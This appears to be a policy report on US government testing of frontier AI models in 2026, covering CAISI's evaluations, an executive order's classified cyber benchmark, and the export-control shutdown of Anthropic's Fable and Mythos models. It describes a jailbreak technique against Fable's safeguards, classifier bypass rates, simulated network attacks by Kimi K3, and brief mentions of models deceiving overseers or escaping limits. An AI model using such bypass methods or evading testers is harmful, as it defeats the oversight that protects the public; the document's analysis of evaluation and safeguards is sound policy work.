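In June 2025 the Trump administration re-established the institute as CAISI. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and research on AI capabilities and security. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated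 the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. It isn't clear what changed. Later in May, Commerce took down the section of its website describing the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

In a typical evaluation, the developer gives CAISI access to a model, sometimes a version with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI staff then test it, alone or with another government body such as UK AISI. This improves on the 2023 order, under which officials would have read a company's account of tests it had designed and run itself. CAISI can try a different jailbreak, give the model more time, or check the logs for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Access after release is also useful, because developers update their models and users find new ways to misuse them.

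CAISI lacks the knowledge to run some tests alone, so it works with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They jointly develop tests and conduct red-teaming and risk assessments. The Energy Department's laboratories are probably the most useful members for nuclear questions, because only people with access to weapons secrets can tell whether a model's answer is both correct and dangerous. The taskforce has no authority over developers, but its members can take findings back to agencies that have powers of their own.

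CAISI can share its findings with the developer and with other agencies, and the public sees them only if CAISI publishes a report. A finding can't delay a release by itself. The developer may decide to wait or add safeguards, perhaps because it wants to stay on good terms with the government or doesn't want to be blamed for an attack. Otherwise, another part of the government has to use a power it already has.

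A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings could refuse to hand over its next model. CAISI's staff therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting the companies they test, even if nobody makes a threat. But developers benefit from free testing by people with security clearances, and in June 2026 OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI. So far developers seem to want more of CAISI's testing.

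### Two published evaluations

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today. CAISI combined the scores into one measure of overall ability and compared it with the record of American models over time. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and was the best Chinese model up to then.

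A lag in months is easy to understand and useful for trade policy. For safety, it suggests that people can now download models roughly as capable as the best American models were eight months earlier, and run them without any company monitoring their use. But the lag is an average, so a model could be eight months behind overall and only two months behind at finding software flaws. A reviewer would care much more about the two-month lag.

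In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI evaluated only the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. The first test, called "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network across four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model a way in.

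In the second test, models had to turn software flaws into working attacks. The highest level of success is a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading US models achieved this in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The intervals below use the Wilson formula from the previous section and count each task as one trial.

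| Test | Model | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Full exploits | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 0% to 9% |
| Full exploits | Leading US models | 20 of 41 | 34% to 64% |

The gap in full exploits is far too large to be luck. The network result is much less precise, and Kimi K3's true success rate could be 2% or 40%. But even one success shows that the model can complete the whole attack, and an attacker who can run it for free may not mind failing nine times. The test also makes the attack easier than it would normally be in practice, since nobody defends the network. UK AISI rightly concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

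Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between the launch and the release, the evaluators reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing and had no duty to act on either institute's findings, still published the weights.

Both evaluations concern Chinese models, and CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that is open to the public. The agreements matter for unreleased American models, and the public knows much less about those tests. The AI Safety Institute announced a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI before the 2025 reorganisation. But outsiders seem to have seen only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026, so they can't really judge the quality of its work on American models, or whether developers changed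 anything because of it.

### The limits of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

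The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A fair argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat it. The dispute also seems to have been about which group should do what. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

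Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, as far as possible, publish its research. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical. He argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and benchmark developers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

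Budd's argument is strongest for open-weight models. Attackers can download these models and test them themselves, so keeping a report secret mainly hides the models' weaknesses from the people deciding whether to use them. Secrecy offers more protection for an unreleased American model, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. CAISI could publish its conclusion without the method, as government security agencies often do with software flaws, but a blanket pause on reports would prevent this.

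The pause wasn't complete, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out about six weeks after the Journal's report. But in November, AP wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Publication may now need special approval, which officials may give more readily for Chinese models, but neither the White House nor Commerce seems to have published a rule.

### Directors, money and questions from Congress

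CAISI had two directors in 2026, and both left within months. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, held the job for four days in April. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

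Burns's removal is the more worrying of the two departures. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer. A government may have good reasons to keep a developer's former employees out of decisions about that developer or its competitors, and recusal rules can do that. If having worked for a company that is out of favour with the government disqualifies someone altogether, CAISI will find it harder to hire, and its staff may wonder which findings could get them fired.

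CAISI is also short of money. Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. AP puts the funding ratio at eight to one, but it starts from a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer from about $15 million, so both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less on testing their models than the United Kingdom does.

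Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised several of these problems in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had ousted Burns and Fall, although the department says Fall resigned. He also asked why CAISI had removed its documents on the testing agreements, why it couldn't publish its assessments, and how the department would handle the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director. He requested answers by 1 September.

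Much of Khanna's letter concerns propaganda, a separate complaint from the one about American models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". According to press reports that Khanna cites, CAISI left this material out of its latest evaluations. If he's right, CAISI had stopped publishing work that the White House had asked for a year earlier, and the wish to protect dangerous cyber knowledge doesn't explain that very well.

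### The new name and the link to the White House

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its second new name in about 16 months. The first had dropped the word "safety", and this one followed Trump's decision in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The change didn't give the centre any power over developers.

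In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. AP's November article about the request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office didn't name the office, so that office may or may not be the new force.

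Critics see the informal reporting as a loss of independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be handled in secret and at the president's discretion. Consumer protection, privacy and civil rights then get less attention. An informal arrangement also makes it hard to find out later whether someone asked the staff to soften a finding, because there may be no written instruction.

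The more hopeful reading is that CAISI needs someone powerful to listen to it. In June 2026 it had a director and a good technical reputation, yet its tests seem to have had little influence when the government acted against Anthropic. A report that reaches the president's advisers before a launch could have more effect than one that stays in the Commerce Department. The White House could also request a larger budget for CAISI, which Congress would have to approve.

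So far, more evidence supports the critics' reading. The pause on reports and the removal of Burns both came before the new arrangement, which suggests that the White House could already steer CAISI. CAISI never had the independence of a court or a central bank, since it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. No new funding had been reported by the time of AP's article. But CAISI could have the president's attention and still be independent. Its staff could brief the White House every week and still publish their findings on a fixed schedule, under a director whom officials could remove only for stated reasons.

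Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, raised a more basic problem in comments to AP. The administration is encouraging the largest companies to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators, and he asked what role that leaves for government testing. CAISI can still offer testers who have access to classified knowledge and are not paid by the developer. The NSA, which now decides which models count as covered frontier models, can offer the same and has a far larger staff.

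## Security agencies and the classified cyber test

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts security agencies in charge of the classified cyber test. Its third section also sets up a period of voluntary government access to models that score above the threshold, but the order has no procedure for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Section 3, step by step

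The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps companies that run critical infrastructure. The Treasury is a surprising choice, but the order also has it lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws, and attackers often target banks. The three bodies only have to consult NIST, even though NIST's centre, CAISI, already tests frontier models.

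In the text published in the Federal Register, the process has five steps:

1. The three bodies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department.
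3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Northgate, the invented developer from earlier in this report, has six weeks until it launches Osprey. If it gives the government the full 30 days and then gives hospitals access, the hospitals have 12 days to find and fix the flaw before the public can use the model. The order sets no minimum for either stage, so Northgate could offer the government three days and the hospitals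 one.

Section 3(c), the clause against compulsory licensing, stops agencies from using section 3 to create a compulsory scheme. It doesn't remove their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic later that month without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If the NSA wrongly labelled Osprey as covered, Northgate would need to rely on another law or a government contract to challenge the decision.

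### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions. The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order shortened this period. The signed order also has the three bodies consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary rather than through NIST's director. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry but thought companies would still fear that a voluntary system might become mandatory.

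BGR calls the 90-day review voluntary, and Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information from the day before the planned signing, also describes a voluntary framework. The Next Web calls the review mandatory, which seems to be a mistake.

The difference between 90 and 30 days matters a lot to a developer. A 90-day wait would use up more than a third of the eight-month lead over Chinese models that CAISI estimated in spring, and a 30-day wait would use up about an eighth, although the developer could keep working on its next model in the meantime. A month is probably enough for testers to run an existing benchmark, since software can make many attempts in parallel, but it is tight if they have to search for jailbreaks, read long logs, or build a new test for an unexpected ability. The Congressional Research Service lists several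 possible gaps in the scheme, including a review too short to identify the risks.

### The unpublished framework

Steps 3 to 5 depend on a framework that sets the terms of access. The White House declared the framework complete on 3 August, and staff went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

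Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table compares the order with their accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
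| Does it cover open models? | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Who reviews? | The NSA's director makes the determination | Several officials, with no single office in charge |
| What do developers hand over? | Access for up to 30 days | A version as close to release as possible |
| How is the model kept safe? | "Appropriate" protections, left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
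| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing stated | Nothing reported |

The order's definition depends only on what a model can do, so an open-weight model could qualify as a covered frontier model, but the reported framework would exclude it. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, since the weeks before release are the only time when a review of an open-weight model could change much. Chinese developers are unlikely to submit their models to the NSA anyway, but the exclusion also applies to American developers. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration might reconsider.

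A source told Fortune's reporter that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also takes the limits on employees' access to mean that a developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. If she is right, this may be the framework's most useful rule, because companies often use a new model internally for months before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

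The reviews seem to have begun before the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. The government had already worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

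### The lawsuit over the text

The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News checked, or on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were asking for answers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued four bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

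The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and it withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index that came with the letter:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government offered on the scheme's legal authority.
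- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The dates of the messages show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so in mid-September. The descriptions imply that at least one model had received the "covered" label, though the index doesn't name any. The White House doesn't seem to have published the framework by early December, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

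### What the order leaves open

The order has no public definition of a covered frontier model, so developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. They can ask, but they will probably have planned the launch by the time there is a model to test.

The order also provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury didn't specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse. It is unclear which agency supplies the staff and computing power for the benchmark. The NSA can probably absorb the cost more easily than CISA or the Treasury, which would give it more influence over the test than the order suggests.

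There are no criteria for trusted partners either. The order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help, but it doesn't say what an organisation has to show to get early access. Early access is valuable commercially as well as for defence, so a bank left off the list could reasonably ask why its competitor is on it. The government says the partners it has cleared come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. If so, early access may depend more on being a large customer of one of those developers than on being a likely target of attack.

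The National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The order is much narrower, since it covers only models above the cyber threshold and lets developers choose whether to take part.

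The benchmark measures only cyber ability. A model could give expert help with a biological weapon, or deceive the people overseeing it, and still fall below the threshold if it were mediocre at hacking. The best models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber test would probably catch most models that are dangerous in other ways. But it could easily miss a specialised biology model, and reviewers couldn't tell from a cyber score which other tests to run.

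The order's largest gap is in what happens after a bad result. A high score makes a model "covered", and the only consequence is that its developer may offer access and help choose partners. The government doesn't have to write an assessment during the 30 days or tell the developer what it found. The order seems intended to give defenders a powerful hacking model first so they can fix their systems. This makes sense for Osprey, because the software's maker can repair the flaw. The approach works less well when repairs take longer than the head start, as they often do in hospitals, and it has no equivalent for a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

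### The NSA as author and judge of the test

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Liu argues that with no outside experts to check the work, nobody can catch mistakes.

The order's text only partly supports this. Section 3(a) has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark together and "determine the threshold". The next sentence reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", and it is unclear which determination this means. It could be the choice of threshold, which is what the previous sentence has the agencies determine. The director would then set the threshold, and section 3(b) would leave the decision on each model to "the Federal Government" in general. It could also be the decision that a particular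 model is covered, as most commentators have read it. In that case the three bodies would write the standard and the director would apply it.

So the order doesn't clearly give the director sole control of both steps. But on either reading, the NSA helps write the test, and its director has the final say on either the threshold or the label. The NSA also knows much more about breaking into computers than the Treasury does, so it will probably do most of the technical work. The objection is overstated as a description of the text, but it may be quite accurate about what happens in practice. The reported framework involves several officials in the review, which spreads the power but also makes it harder to find out who made a mistake.

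It isn't unusual for one agency to write a standard and apply it. The US car safety agency does both with little controversy. Such an agency stays honest because it publishes its standards, takes comments on drafts and has to defend its decisions in court. Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA's criteria won't go through public comment, and the order creates no right of appeal. The lack of these checks is probably a bigger problem than the overlap of roles.

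The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. Because the agency gains early access to a model by calling it covered, it has some reason to set the threshold low, even if its staff wouldn't misjudge a model on purpose. An outside check would make the result easier to trust.

### Assessment by federal research centres

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for long-term work but doesn't run, as outside assessors. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of cyber work for the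 agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The centres would do the assessments, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the decisions. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services and the government decides whether agencies may use them. She also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

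A second assessor could catch many of the NSA's errors. If the NSA and a research centre each missed one dangerous model in ten, and their errors were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. Their errors would be closely related if they ran the same benchmark, so the centre would need the freedom to design its own tests.

These centres are independent of developers, but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre might hesitate to tell its main funder that the funder's flagship test is poor. Choosing a centre with a different sponsor, or letting the assessor report to Congress as well, could partly solve this.

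Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist. She doesn't estimate how many days the extra assessment would take. If the centre started after the NSA had finished and needed ten days, the NSA would have only 20 of the 30 days for its tests. The two could work at the same time, but the developer would then have to secure access to its unreleased model at two sites. The centre might need less time and fewer resources if it checked the benchmark between launches, which wouldn't delay any release, and examined only a few models directly.

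### The arguments over secrecy

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. Developers might train on a published test, and a good cyber test probably includes flaws and techniques that the NSA knows about and its adversaries don't. There is also a reasonable case for protecting the list of trusted partners, because a thief could use it to learn which organisations hold an unreleased hacking model.

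On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't say which systems were affected. Withholding the names is defensible, since naming a weak system before its users can replace it would be reckless, but under this approach outsiders have to take the agencies' conclusion on trust.

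If the framework contains what the order asked for, it is a different kind of document, covering confidentiality terms, security rules for the model, and a way to choose partners. One critic told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the text and argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records".

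A company that wasn't at the August meeting has to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to submit its model. Nolan reports that small and open-source developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models labeled "government-approved", a label that open models may have no way to earn. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, and thinks a voluntary scheme with many participants could become the expected standard of care. If it did, developers who hadn't seen the terms would be under pressure to meet them.

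The government's explanations are not very consistent. In August, an official told Axios that even unclassified things need not be broadcast to everyone, which suggested that the framework wasn't classified. In October, the government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national security information, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely, or somebody classified the text later. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the claim is justified.

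That may take a long time. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of these records "is measured in weeks", because new models are going through the review now. The best solution is probably to publish the framework with any sensitive passages blacked out and keep the benchmark secret. The government says it can't separate any part for release. This is hard to believe of an entire document about access terms, although nobody outside the government can check.

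### NSPM-11 and the AI Security Center

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on using AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. The systems they adopt should be reliable and controllable.

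The memorandum also directs the NSA to work with companies through its AI Security Center, alongside the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, joint testing and technical help. The main purpose is to prevent people from stealing or tampering with models. That protection doesn't make a model safe to release, because paying customers could still use a fully secured Osprey to break into hospital networks.

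The two kinds of work overlap, since testers who find a model escaping its limits have also found a security problem. In October, the Super Intelligence Security Center, which appears to be the same center under a new name, helped CAISI and CISA write the voluntary practices for such incidents, according to Executive Gov.

NSPM-11 makes the NSA's position more awkward because the agency is now instructed to help deploy frontier models while also judging how dangerous they are. A finding that a model is hard to control could delay a tool that the NSA's own analysts want. But an agency that plans to rely on a model also has a good reason to look for its faults.

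### Nuclear-risk testing at the Energy Department

The Energy Department has no named role in section 3 of the order, although testing AI models for nuclear risks depends on its access to weapons secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A developer can't simply write a test with an answer key, because the key would be secret too.

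The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, therefore does this testing. Its specialists question a model and assess the answers. Anthropic has worked with the NNSA since 2024 and says the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it. The two have also developed a classifier, a program that separates conversations containing worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine.

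This arrangement is voluntary, as is the department's work with CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. Northgate might have to strengthen Osprey's safeguards knowing that the model did badly on the nuclear test but not which answers were the problem. The NNSA could then retest the model, so repeated access matters more here than in a cyber test, where the developer can see for itself whether an attack worked.

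The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask a court to stop someone from disclosing nuclear secrets, a power it lacks for most other dangerous information. In 1979 the government used this power to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. It isn't clear how a court would apply the law to a model that might produce a secret if somebody asked the right question.

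## Enforcement through existing powers: the 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 law on sensitive exports to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Commerce relied on export law because no federal agency had a power designed for limiting such releases.

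### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block apparent requests for help with an attack.

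Before launching Fable, Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they hadn't objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

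Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found what they considered a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies called officials. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the NSA concluded that users could remove Fable's safeguards.

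Anthropic said officials phoned at 1 pm on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. An administration official told Axios that the government had by then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could access the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Jassy's call.

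### Two accounts of the bypass

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials said the workaround unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

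Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

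Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, gave the most detailed public description of the technique after Anthropic asked her to assess Amazon's report. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*, she wrote that the researchers asked Fable to fix open-source code containing known vulnerabilities and some flaws they had planted. They then assembled its output by hand, over several steps, into scripts that test patches. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

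Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which its first statement had left out. Every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

This evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, and the government doesn't seem to have published anything that contradicts it. Still, the evidence doesn't fully address the government's concern. Even if the outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, someone could use the same technique on a harder target, and the model behind Fable's safeguards is far stronger than Haiku. A reviewer would want to try the technique on tasks that only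 Mythos can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability and officials say it exposed all of it, but neither has published a test that would settle the question.

The order may have had other causes besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked, but by then the security agencies trusted Anthropic less.

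### The withdrawal and the repaired safeguards

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. More than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter arguing that the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk of the model reaching the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

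Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), therefore seems about right.

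Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Record also reports CAISI's endorsement, in its account of Anthropic's announcement. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick said only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither he nor CAISI seems to have published the results, the number of attempts or a pass mark.

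If CAISI did find the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the model had to be taken down. Perhaps CAISI judged the safeguards as a whole, while the NSA judged a single weakness in them. A published standard would have made clear which assessment counts.

The only available figure comes from Anthropic, which says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the failure rate matters much less, but an outside tester should check claims like this. The figure also covers only one technique, and the classifier now flags more harmless coding requests.

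Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
2. How many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
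4. How easily other people can find it.

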